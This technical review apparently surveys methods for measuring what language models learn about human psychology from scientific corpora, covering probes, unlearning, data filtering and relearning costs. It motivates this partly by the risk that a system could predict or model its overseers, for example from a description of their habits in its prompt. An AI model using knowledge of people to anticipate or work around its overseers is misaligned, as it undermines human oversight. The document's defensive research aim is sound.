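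Even the better models relied partly on wording. The 7 and 13 billion parameter Olmo2 models recognised a false belief more often than chance when the last sentence contained a verb like "thinks", but did worse than chance when that sentence described only where the character looked. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also makes people more inclined to assume a false belief. A test that always uses the word would therefore overstate what a model can infer from the events of the story.

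Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, also affects how well a model predicts people. In the Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues compared pretrained base models from three families with their post-trained versions, and the base model predicted people better in almost every pair. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for models tuned to reason step by step. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the gap from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-trained models' top answers also matched people's answers less often, so overconfidence alone does not explain the gap.

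A researcher comparing field corpora should therefore test base models, because differences in post-training could hide differences in what the models learned from the corpora. False-belief stories complicate this advice. Rivière and colleagues found that post-training markedly improved the 13 billion parameter model on the hardest kind, in which the character holds a false belief that the sentence does not mention. This is probably because the stories have a correct answer and post-training rewards correct answers, whereas a model's score on Psych-201 also depends on predicting people's mistakes. A developer who plans to release a post-trained system should run the false-belief test on that version too.

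### Test items in the training data

A model may appear to understand people when it has only memorized the test. Psych-101 is public, so its transcripts could end up in ordinary web data. If they are in the base corpus, they help both models in a comparison and leave less room for improvement from the field corpus. Transcripts in the field corpus help only the model trained on it, which inflates its gain.

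A dataset of scientific papers is more likely to contain results from the test tasks in some fields than in others. Psych-101 includes data from a study of exploration in people with psychotic illness and a study of learning in people with amnesia, and a corpus of psychiatry or neuroscience could easily contain the papers that reported those results. A model trained on that corpus would have learned something true about people, but the gain would be largest on the experiments that the field had published, and might be a poor guide to the model's performance in other situations.

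The researcher could remove from the corpus any paper that reports an experiment in the test, or use only experiments conducted after the corpus was complete. Writing new items is safer still. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wanted to reuse altered false-belief stories that an earlier model had failed on, but the stories were openly available and newer models might have trained on them, so they wrote new stories on the same principles. The passages that Trott and colleagues used date from 2023 and are now public too, so a developer measuring a new corpus should write more. Trott and colleagues also point out that this kind of contamination is virtually impossible to detect when developers keep their training data private.

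### Models too weak to register a difference

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that every model scores at chance. Two fields could then reveal very different amounts about people and still receive the same score.

Some existing tests have this problem even with ordinary web-trained models. In the odd-one-out task, guessing among three objects gives a surprise of 1.58 bits. The 14-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 averaged 1.63 bits, worse than guessing, but its surprise fell to 1.14 bits after fine-tuning on other participants' sessions. On a mental arithmetic task from Psych-201, where guessing gives one bit, the five base models in the Qwen3 family scored between 0.98 and 1.04.

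One remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same set of human responses before testing it. Like online coding, this credits a field for knowledge that the model could not use immediately. Too much fine-tuning can erase the differences the researcher is looking for. A Qwen3 model ten times larger than another predicted Psych-101 about 0.09 bits better before fine-tuning, but only 0.02 bits better afterwards. On experiments outside Psych-101, the advantage hardly shrank, from 0.17 bits to 0.15. It therefore seems best to fine-tune on some experiments and test on different ones.

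Probabilities also show smaller changes in performance than right-or-wrong scores do. With 192 passages, a model that is right 56 per cent of the time has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and more if versions of the same story tend to be right or wrong together, so a field that raised accuracy by three points could go unnoticed. If a model's probability for the correct location rises from 0.30 to 0.45, it still gets the item wrong, but its surprise falls from 1.74 to 1.15 bits.

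A good test set would also range from easy items, which weak models can partly solve, to hard ones. For example, it could include stories in which the character saw everything as an easier version of stories about false beliefs.

### General skill mistaken for psychology

A field corpus can improve a model's score on psychology items without teaching it anything about people. It may teach the model to follow long passages, keep track of objects or handle numbers, all of which help on psychology tests. De Haan and colleagues studied models trained to reason step by step, which did better on theory-of-mind tests, which ask about other people's mental states. They attribute the improvement mainly to the models finding the right answer more reliably, and consider it less plausible that the models acquired a new way of reasoning about minds.

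To correct for this, the researcher gives the models control items of equal difficulty with no people in them, and subtracts:

specific gain = gain on psychology items − gain on control items

Suppose that two fields give the following gains, in bits per response. The figures are invented.

| Field | Psychology items | Control items | Specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
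| B | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Field A improves the psychology score more, but most of its improvement also appears on the control items. Field B has the larger gain specific to psychology. If the margin of error on each gain is 0.005 bits and the errors are independent, the margin on the difference between a field's psychology and control gains is about 0.007 bits. Field A's psychology-specific gain could then be zero, but field B's could not.

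Good control items are hard to write. Shapira and colleagues used stories and asked where a character will look for an object, where the object really is, and where it was at the start. The last two questions check whether the model followed the story. Rivière and colleagues asked similar questions and added others about who had moved the object. The larger models generally learned to answer the control questions earlier and more accurately than the questions about beliefs. The control questions are therefore too easy to serve as matched controls, and the stories still contain people.

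A closer match for a false-belief story would pose the same logical problem without involving a person's beliefs. For example, a printed map shows a bakery on the left side of a street, and the bakery later moves to the right. To answer where the map shows the bakery, a model must keep an outdated record separate from the current facts, as it must in a false-belief story. A researcher could write stories in pairs, one about a person's belief and one about an outdated map or label, matched on length, number of possible answers and average surprisal under the base model.

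Controls for predicting people's choices should be noisy, as human responses are. Greater skill could reduce a model's surprise much further on items with definite answers, such as questions about a map, than on human choices. The control could instead be the moves of a simple computer program that makes random errors about as often as people do. Binz and colleagues used an experiment of this kind to test Centaur. Players of four economic games had to predict the moves of either a person or an artificial agent whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur, taking the part of a player, correctly predicted about 64 per cent of the human moves and 35 per cent of the agent's.

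Adding a control corpus with little psychology in it guards against the same mistake. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* makes a similar comparison using 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. On Psych-101, the base version averaged 1.33 bits (lower is better), a version tuned to follow general instructions averaged 1.41, and a version fine-tuned on Psych-101 itself averaged 0.92. Evidently, not all extra training makes a model better at predicting people.

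Subtracting the control gain can remove too much. If field A taught the model to follow complicated stories, that skill would help it predict its overseers, but the subtraction would remove it because it helps equally with maps. A developer who wants to know how well the finished system can predict people should use the uncorrected score. The specific gain is more useful for deciding which field to exclude, since a developer could probably get general skill from many fields and would lose little of it by leaving out field B.

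## Probing a model's internal representations

Held-out tasks score a model's answers, but a model can hold information that its answers don't use. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) asked language models how memorable people find words and sentences, and the answers did not correlate with the human results. After fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the models generally matched people and beat strong theory-based baselines. A few hundred examples seem too few to teach a model from nothing what makes a sentence memorable, so much of the information was probably there already.

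A probe is a small predictor trained on a model's internal activations. It looks for information about people that the model has learned but doesn't use in its answers. Later training could bring that information out, which matters if the system is supposed to know little about people. A developer who tests only answers might approve a science corpus that has taught the model a good deal about people.

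### Fitting a linear probe

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. In a typical probing study, a researcher records the activations for many words, fits a simple formula that predicts people's responses to each word from them, and tests the formula on words left out of the fitting.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models. As targets, they used 58 kinds of word norm and 9,966 words from psychNorms, a public collection. Word norms are measurements psychologists have gathered for individual words, such as how pleasant people find a word or how quickly they recognise it. To get a word's activations, Tikhomirova and Wulff gave each model the word alone, put it in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", or averaged over 50 web sentences containing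 it.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Tikhomirova and Wulff chose the weights by ridge regression, which minimises:

Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + α × Σ (weight)²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the probe would fit chance patterns, since some of these models have more than 5,000 activations per layer and each probe trained on only 3,200 words. The researchers then scored the probe on 800 unseen words:

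R² = 1 − Σ (rating − predicted rating)² / Σ (rating − average rating)²

An R² of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average rating every time, and a negative R² means it does worse. To predict choices instead of ratings, a researcher would use a probe that gives a probability for each option.

### When the probe does the learning

The usual objection is that the probe learned the task from the thousands of human ratings used to train it, and the model contributed little. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a model's activations preserve its whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. In the extreme case, someone could build a good model of human psychology on top of a network trained only on enzyme chemistry, and wrongly attribute its success to the enzyme data.

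Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect when a probe memorises labels instead of reading them from the model's representations. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of English predicts these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

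| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes label real tags almost equally well, but the large neural network can also memorise a nearly arbitrary list, which is a good reason to use linear probes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, when selectivity is low, it is unclear whether a probe relied on the property of interest or on something irrelevant.

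Tikhomirova and Wulff adapted the idea by shuffling the ratings among the words. But each word appears only once in their data, so memorising the training words cannot help a probe predict ratings for the test words, and its R² should be about zero at best. Their shuffled probes scored between −0.58 and −0.01 because they had fitted noise. Subtracting these negative scores makes selectivity larger than the original score. For example, a probe with an R² of 0.30 and a shuffled score of −0.20 has a selectivity of 0.50, although it explains only 30 per cent of the variation in ratings. Rankings of fields by selectivity should therefore include both the original and shuffled scores.

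Control tasks can also mislead when a probe can memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe labelled about 94 per cent of real tags correctly and 74 per cent of random ones. It had the lowest selectivity of any probe in the study, but other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Activations that make a word easy to identify also make its random tag easy to look up, and Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's layers differ in how easily words can be identified from them.

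Description length avoids some of these problems because it counts how much a probe must learn as well as how accurate it becomes. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe tested by Voita and Titov was less accurate on the real tags (93.7 per cent) than on the random ones (96.3 per cent), but the real tags took 163 kilobits to transmit, compared with 267 for the random tags. On the next layer, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random tags 470.

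### Comparing with an untrained model

An untrained network, whose weights are still random, is another useful baseline. It produces different activations for different words, so a probe can learn something from them. Voita and Titov report that probe accuracy often differs little between trained and untrained models.

To measure a field's effect, a researcher would also need a model trained on the base corpus alone. The scores below are invented.

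| Model | R² on held-out ratings |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.06 |
| Trained on the base corpus | 0.21 |
| Base corpus and enzyme papers | 0.23 |
| Base corpus and psychiatry papers | 0.30 |

Most of what the probe can read comes from the base corpus. Adding psychiatry papers raises R² by 0.09, or about 0.09 bits per rating by the usual conversion, while adding enzyme papers contributes about 0.02 bits. A control corpus would show how much of each gain would come from adding any text.

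Vocabulary is another problem for science-only models. A model that has rarely seen the word "grief" will represent it poorly, so a psychiatry corpus might raise the score simply by using the word more often. The test words should therefore be ones that appear reasonably often in every corpus. This would exclude many of the words that best reveal whether a model knows about people, so the scores would probably understate the gap between fields.

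### Removing what the probe found

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry some information, but not that the model uses it. Amnesic probing is one way to test whether it does. The researcher deletes the information from the activations, runs the rest of the network, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) demonstrated this on BERT by deleting information about parts of speech and measuring the effect on the words the model predicted.

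For a linear probe, the weights point in a particular direction in the space of possible activations. If w is that direction, scaled to a length of one, and h is a list of activations, the researcher replaces h with:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Suppose h is (3, 1) and w is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 2.6, so h′ is (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08), or (1.44, −1.08). The old probe now gives the same output for every word. A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so the researcher repeats the process until probes no longer find it.

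In a psychology version, the researcher could remove the directions that predict how pleasant or threatening words are, then measure how much the model's prediction loss rises on held-out human choices. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the rise came from general damage. If the loss barely rose, the model was probably not using that information for those choices. This would give a safety developer only limited reassurance, because fine-tuning could teach the model to use the information later.

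### Word ratings from text, behaviour and brain data

The closest existing study to a ranking of data by psychological content is *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (Hussain, Mata and colleagues, 2024), which introduced psychNorms. It compared word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing individual words, from very different sources. It did not probe language models.

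Ten sets of vectors came from text such as web pages, Wikipedia and Twitter. Another ten came from behaviour, including the words people think of when they see a given word, similarity judgements, and ratings of how strongly a word evokes sight or touch. Six came from what the study calls brain data, including brain scans, electrical recordings and eye movements from people reading or listening. The largest behavioural source contains about 3.6 million word associations, far less data than the text sources contain.

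Hussain and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict 292 norms in 27 categories from each set of vectors, except two behavioural sets that had too many gaps or too few words. The median R² was 0.38 for text, 0.22 for behaviour and −0.04 for brain data, which means probes on brain data typically did slightly worse than guessing the average. The middle half of the behavioural results ran from 0.08 to 0.36, so some behavioural sources came close to the text median.

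The brain result does not rule out psychological information in the brain. The probes had much less brain data to learn from, with datasets covering between 579 and 7,490 words, compared with at least 32,800 for text. Some brain datasets had nearly as many measurements per word as they had words, which makes it hard to separate real patterns from noise, and brain recordings are already noisy. The participants had also been reading or listening to whole sentences, and earlier processing used crude rules to extract a vector for each word, such as assuming a fixed four-second delay between a word and the brain's response. Hussain and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about other forms of brain data.

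Differences in sample size also make it harder to compare text with behaviour, so part of the comparison was repeated on identical sets of words. This test combined the best text vectors with either a second set of text vectors or the best behavioural ones. The behavioural vectors helped more with dominance, or how much control a word suggests (by 0.08 in R²), arousal, or its emotional intensity (0.07), and valence, or its pleasantness (0.05). The second set of text vectors helped more with properties such as word frequency and how quickly people recognise a word. A relatively small behavioural dataset can therefore add information about emotion that a huge amount of text lacks.

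The single median for each source hides this, and would also do so in a ranking of life sciences. Some of the 292 norms, such as word frequency and part of speech, describe language rather than people. A corpus of plant genetics papers could do well on these without revealing anything about human motives. A ranking for safety should separately report the norms for emotion, goals and social or moral meaning. Even these only describe how people react to isolated words, not what a person believes or can be persuaded of.

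The later study by Tikhomirova and Wulff found that the final layer was never the best one to probe, for any norm in any model. Giving a model some context for each word, instead of the word alone, raised median selectivity by 0.112, and this choice mattered about as much as the choice of model. In the invented example above, the psychiatry papers raised R² by just 0.09. Two research groups could easily rank the same fields differently because one probed the last layer and the other a middle one. To avoid this, researchers should probe every layer in every model, choose the best layer using one set of words, and report its score on another.

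Tikhomirova and Wulff also found that word frequency and similar properties were easiest to read from early layers, and emotional and social properties from later ones. The order was broadly similar across the ten models, all of which were trained on general text. Nobody appears to have checked whether a model trained only on science would show the same pattern.

### Shared machinery for beliefs and conversation

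Word ratings are very different from the ability to infer someone's beliefs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether language models use the same internal mechanisms to infer beliefs as they use for pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or hints. If they do, a field corpus that improved a model's pragmatics might also help it reason about minds.

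In a first test of 48 models, those that did well on 22 datasets about mental states also tended to do well on 16 datasets about pragmatics, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's score on mental states predicted its pragmatics score better than its scores on two tests of general language ability did.

Scores could correlate because separate mechanisms each improve with model size, so the researchers intervened in 20 of the models. They compared each unit's activity on pairs of story types, such as stories about a person with a false belief and stories about an outdated bus schedule. They selected the units that responded most differently, up to 1 per cent of the total, and set their activity to zero. As a control, they switched off the same number of units that responded least differently.

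Averaged over models and methods, switching off the selected units reduced performance on both mental states and pragmatics more than switching off the control units did. But the difference was only about a quarter of the total drop for each, which suggests that most of the harm came from disabling units at all, regardless of which ones. The researchers had also predicted that pragmatics would suffer more than general language ability, but the data did not clearly support this.

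Performance on entity tracking, which means following where things are and what has happened to them, fell about as much as performance on reasoning about minds. The shared machinery may therefore partly be a general skill at following stories. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. It is a reason to include pragmatics among the tests used to rank fields, but it does not show that reading hedged or ironic scientific prose teaches a model to infer beliefs.

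### The unlearning entanglement score

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of some training data from a finished model without training it again. Researchers in this area use "entanglement" to mean that a model represents the data it should forget and the data it should keep in overlapping ways. They have a formula for this kind of entanglement, which is different from the entanglement of a scientific field.

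Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, take the activations φ of each example from the layer before a network's output. R is the set to keep, S is the set to forget, μ_R and μ_S are their average activations, and μ is the average over both sets together. The entanglement score is:

ES = [ (1/|R|) Σ (φᵢ − μ_R)² + (1/|S|) Σ (φⱼ − μ_S)² ] / ½[ (μ_R − μ)² + (μ_S − μ)² ]

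The numerator measures how widely each set is scattered around its own average, and the denominator measures how far apart the averages are. A high score means the two sets are spread out and overlap heavily. Zhao and colleagues tested the score on image classifiers, and every unlearning method they tried worked less well when the score was high.

A researcher could compute this score between a field corpus and psychology texts by running passages from each through a language model, with the field in place of R and psychology in place of S. If each set has a variance of 1 and their averages are 4 units apart, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. If the averages are only 2 units apart, it rises to 2. The sets should be the same size, because μ moves towards the larger one. With nine field passages for every psychology passage, the second score would fall from 2 to about 1.2, even though the averages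 would still be 2 units apart.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this calculation in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia and compared how the models represented biology articles, articles on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and everything else. In five of the models, they confined what the model learned from biology to a small part of the network for some or all of training. The more they did this, the further biology separated from the other subjects, according to this score and two other measures of distance. With less overlap, unlearning biology did less damage to the model's other abilities, by a factor of about four for two of the three unlearning methods.

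Wybitul and colleagues also warn that the scores' absolute values cannot be compared between different pairs of subjects. The life sciences therefore cannot be ranked by computing each field's score against psychology and sorting the results. In Zhao and colleagues' work, for example, a score of about 1,077 counted as medium entanglement in one image collection, and a score of 964 counted as low in another.

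Part of the reason is that a varied field gets a high score just for being varied. If the field's variance were 5 instead of 1 in the example above, its score at a distance of 2 would be 6 instead of 2. Neuroscience, which covers a wide range of subjects, might therefore outscore a narrower field that is just as close to psychology. Style could also matter. Enzyme papers and psychology papers are both academic prose, so a model might represent them as more alike than a psychology paper and a novel about grief.

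Wybitul and colleagues dealt with the scale problem by reporting how much each score differed from its value in a normally trained model. Someone studying a field could likewise compare a model trained on the base corpus with one also trained on the field. But it isn't clear whether the score should rise or fall. A model that learned a lot about people from psychiatry papers might also get better at telling those papers apart from psychology texts, which would lower the score.

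Unlearning might give a more useful measurement. Wybitul and colleagues found that erasing biology did more harm to neighbouring subjects than to distant ones. A researcher could erase psychology from a model trained on all the life sciences and record how much its loss rose on each field's papers. If the loss rose more on immunology papers than on plant genetics papers, the model's knowledge of immunology probably overlaps more with its knowledge of psychology. This would still measure how much a field depends on psychology, not how much a model would learn about people from that field's papers.

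## Training with a field removed, then returned

The most direct way to find out what a model learns from a field is to train one model with the field's data and another without it, then compare what they can do. The comparison captures everything the model learned from the field, including things no classifier or probe would have found. This method also takes the most compute, because each comparison needs a new training run. Nobody appears to have done this with the life sciences and then tested the models on human psychology. Several teams have done it with other subjects, mostly to see whether filtering the training data can stop a model from learning something dangerous.

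### Medicine removed, biology kept

Rathi and Radford used the classifiers described earlier to filter medicine out of FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, while trying to keep biology, the field closest to medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One filter dropped whole documents. Another, called loss masking, left medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The strictest, token removal, also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never saw it.

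They tested each model's loss on PubMed articles for medicine, biology preprints for the neighbouring field, and physics, mathematics and philosophy papers for general ability. To make the rise in medical loss easier to interpret, they expressed it as a waste of computing power:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. If each filtered model trained for 7,000 hours, an unfiltered model would predict medical text as well as the token-filtered one after about an hour, and as well as the document-filtered one after about 230 hours. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

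Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models multiple-choice tests. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or non-science subjects. Rathi and Radford then asked the models health questions that people often search for, and had another language model judge the answers. Token filtering made the answers ten to twenty times less correct, and three to four times less relevant and coherent. One filtered model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

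That answer fits what the filter left in. It kept psychiatry and psychology because Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine excluded them, so the experiment doesn't measure what a model loses without them. Testing the same models on psychology would still measure how much the removed subjects, such as immunology and neurology, together contribute to what a model learns about people.

When the researchers began filtering 40 per cent of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective than when they filtered from the start. Removing a field only from the last part of training would therefore fail to measure most of what the field teaches. The researchers also deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A few psychiatry papers left in a "no psychiatry" corpus could thus hide much of the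 field's contribution.

The model in *Deep Ignorance* was larger, at 6.9 billion parameters. Marosi and Antal note that it resisted attempts to restore the filtered knowledge with 300 million tokens of further training. But Rathi and Radford point out that it could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. A model trained only on science could presumably use a description of an overseer's habits in the same way.

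### Damage to neighbouring fields

Removing one subject from the training data often weakens a model's performance on related subjects, and the size of this effect is a measure of how entangled the fields are. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured it in models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article one topic, and biology made up 3.7 per cent of the 3.7 billion training tokens. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

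The model trained with the strict filter had a higher loss on biology than the one trained with the weak filter, so the weakly filtered model had learned some biology from articles on related subjects. Removing only the biology articles also raised the loss on the three related subjects above that of an unfiltered model, although all the articles on those subjects were still in the training data.

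Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more of their training on the remaining text and had a lower loss than the unfiltered model on general subjects such as history and culture. The same effect would distort a psychology experiment. If enzyme chemistry were removed from a mixed corpus, the model would train more on psychiatry and might predict people better, giving enzyme chemistry a negative score. A researcher could avoid this by replacing the removed field with an equal amount of text from a subject such as physics.

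Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give the clearest numbers. They removed the most medical fifth of FineWeb-Edu by token count and scored each model by its loss on the correct answers to test questions, which gives a usable signal even for models too small to choose the right answer. The table shows how much filtering raised the loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects |
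|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +0.01 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |

At every size, loss on biology rose by a quarter to a third as much as loss on medicine, while loss on other subjects hardly changed. Medical text may teach biology, or the filter, which removed a fifth of the corpus, may have removed some biology pages too. Glarou and Jaggi also tested a token filter, which removes medical words and leaves the rest of the page. It raised both losses about twice as much as the page filter did, but the rise for biology was again a quarter to a third of the rise for medicine. This makes it less likely that the effect on biology came simply from discarded biology pages, although a token filter can also mislabel biology.

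A psychology experiment could use the same ratio. A researcher would remove immunology, for example, and divide the rise in loss on psychology items by the rise in loss on immunology items. The ratio helps account for differences in field size by comparing the model's lost knowledge of people with its lost knowledge of the field. However, losses on different tests are not on a common scale, so a field with an unusually hard test could get a misleading ratio.

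### Corpus support

A model that has trained for longer is better at almost everything, including skills whose examples it never saw, so a comparison between a filtered and an unfiltered model depends on when in training each is measured. Marosi and Antal therefore compare models at the same background loss, which is their average error on everything outside the withheld skill.

Their main example is again replies to check in chess. They kept every move in the text but removed some of the replies to check from the loss, so the model read these replies without being trained to predict them. They call the fraction of replies kept in the loss f. They scored the skill as the probability a model gave to legal replies, divided by the total probability it gave to legal replies and to moves that leave the king in check.

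Keeping only 10 per cent of the replies delayed learning of the skill. Models of 9.7 million parameters had to reduce their background loss by a further 0.40 nats before reaching the same score of 0.70. Removing an equal share of randomly chosen moves caused no delay.

Marosi and Antal derive the size of the loss from two reference models with the same background loss, one trained on all of the skill's examples (f = 1) and one trained on none (f = 0). They use odds, meaning the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of an illegal one. For a model trained on a fraction f, they assume:

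odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

Corpus support, introduced earlier, is written τ. If the skill's own examples contribute 1 and the rest of the corpus contributes τ, then a model that saw no examples has a share τ/(1 + τ) of the full odds. Dividing the equation by odds(1) gives:

odds(f)/odds(1) = f + (1 − f) × τ/(1 + τ) = (f + τ)/(1 + τ)

The natural logarithm of odds is measured in logits, so withholding examples shifts the model's score by:

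shift = ln((f + τ)/(1 + τ))

With no examples, a corpus support of 0.15 gives a shift of −2.0 logits, and a support of 0.015 gives −4.2. These are roughly the values the chess models had early and late in training. The shifts apply to individual positions, and the average score across all positions moved only 0.55 to 0.67 times as much.

The formula predicted the results of 15 partly trained small chess models to within about 0.04 logits, without being fitted to them. For models of 7 billion parameters trained on only 30 per cent of the examples stating a country's capital, the error was 0.14 logits, less than half the difference between two training runs that started from different random weights. The unfitted formula did worse on six skills in other areas, including the board game Othello, strings that describe molecules and the grammar of web text. Its errors were 0.26 to 0.80 logits on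 five of them and 1.7 on the sixth. Fitting it separately at each background loss reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42. Human psychology is broader and messier than any of these skills, so a researcher should expect to fit the formula.

One experiment comes close to scoring a field. Marosi and Antal suspected that the corpus support for answering check in chess came from positions outside check in which a careless move would expose the king, so they removed those positions from the loss. Corpus support fell by 63 per cent. Removing random groups of positions reduced it by 33 or 19 per cent, close to the share of positions removed. The same procedure would score immunology by removing it from the loss and measuring how much corpus support for psychology falls.

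### How quickly a withheld skill comes back

How quickly a model learns a skill once the data is returned shows how close it already was to that skill. Marosi and Antal put the replies to check back into the loss at different points in training and counted the tokens each model needed to reach a fixed score. The acquisition cost is this count divided by the number of tokens a new model of the same size needs from the start.

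The training needed from the most advanced checkpoint of each chess run was between 0.10 and 0.78 per cent. It rises to between 3.1 and 7.5 per cent if the count includes the 50 preparatory steps that restart the training algorithm, although none of those steps contains a reply to check.

The saving could have come from a general ability to learn quickly, so the researchers also taught the models a false rule, made by scrambling the move labels with one fixed permutation. The false rule was exactly as predictable as the real one, and new models learned both in about the same number of tokens. Models that had trained on the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the false rule as for the real one, so much of their saving was specific to real chess.

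The number of tokens needed to reach a target depended on what the researchers call the surplus, which is how far above the target, in logits, a fully trained model with the same background loss would be. For example, if the target is a probability of 60 per cent on legal replies, a fully trained model might give them 80 per cent, a surplus of about one logit. At a surplus of zero, chess models needed about 30 per cent of the tokens a new model would need. Each additional logit of surplus reduced the number of tokens needed about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold for molecular strings.

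As the chess models improved, the gap caused by the missing examples widened but took less data to close. An invented example shows how both can happen. Early in training, a model trained with the examples gives legal replies a probability of 80 per cent. With a corpus support of 0.15, a model that saw no examples gives them 34 per cent. Later, the first model reaches 98 per cent, but corpus support has fallen to 0.015, so the second reaches only 42 per cent. The gap has grown from 46 to 56 percentage points. But the first model's surplus over the 60 per cent goal has also grown, so the missing skill takes less data to learn.

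General progress gives the model most of what the skill needs, such as keeping track of the pieces and knowing which moves are strong. The missing part is small, but the model scores much worse until it learns it. In a model of 64 million parameters, the first million tokens after the replies returned moved a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check. The model's ranking of the legal replies did not change, because it had already learned which ones were good. The returned replies changed the model's weights by about 1.5 per cent of their overall size. Adding that change to later checkpoints of the same model gave them the skill without further training.

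A low score did not show how much more data a model needed to learn the skill, which matters for safety. Among models that scored close to the minimum, ranking pairs of training runs by score gave the correct order of data needed 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Ranking them by a measure based on the surplus did so 85 per cent of the time. Two science-only models could therefore both fail a psychology test even though one needs a hundred times as much data about people as the other to pass it.

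Marosi and Antal repeated the test with a whole subject. They filtered the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model to reduce the programming language Rust to 3 per cent of its normal share. The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an unfiltered model. After they put the Rust text back, the model closed half of this gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. The gap in writing programs also narrowed. At first, 18 per cent of the model's attempts compiled, meaning they were valid enough to run, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. After further training equal to 13 per cent of its original tokens, the figures were 37 and 41 per cent.

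The 2.1 per cent figure understates how much Rust the filtered model needed, because it leaves out about 259,000 Rust tokens that passed the filter and that the model had already read. Counting those, it had read 28 per cent as much Rust as the unfiltered model had when it first reached that accuracy. The Rust result also comes from a single filtered model. The work is a preprint, and another team needs to repeat its finding about how much data relearning takes, in particular, before anyone relies on it.

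Relearning tests are also a common check on machine unlearning. Marosi and Antal cite an influential 2024 example by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger among the evidence that models regain suppressed abilities with little further training, and they found the same in their own chess models. Models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the goal as models that had learned the skill and then had it removed. Keeping 3 per cent of the replies throughout training cut the number of tokens needed later to a quarter. A developer who wants a model to stay ignorant of people would therefore do better to leave the data out from the start than to remove the knowledge later, and even a small remainder could help the model catch up.

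The four studies of filtered models give very different relearning costs.

| Study | What the researchers removed | What the filtered model had to reach | Data it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | The unfiltered model's medical loss | Under 0.2% of pretraining tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology (weak filter) | The unfiltered model's biology loss | 85 million biology tokens |
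| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | The unfiltered model's PubMed loss | 0.1 million PubMed tokens |
| Marosi and Antal | Rust (97%) | Half the gap in accuracy | 9.4 million tokens of ordinary mixed text |

To catch up with the unfiltered model, the Wikipedia model needed about 60 per cent as many biology tokens as the unfiltered model was trained on in total. The medical model needed an amount of text equal to a tiny fraction of one per cent of its pretraining data. The difference probably comes partly from the kind of text. The Wikipedia model was trained and tested on Wikipedia articles. The medical model was trained on web pages and tested on PubMed papers, and the web pages probably did little to teach its unfiltered counterpart the style of scientific papers. Fine-tuning on PubMed teaches that style as well as medicine, so the filtered model could catch up without learning much medicine.

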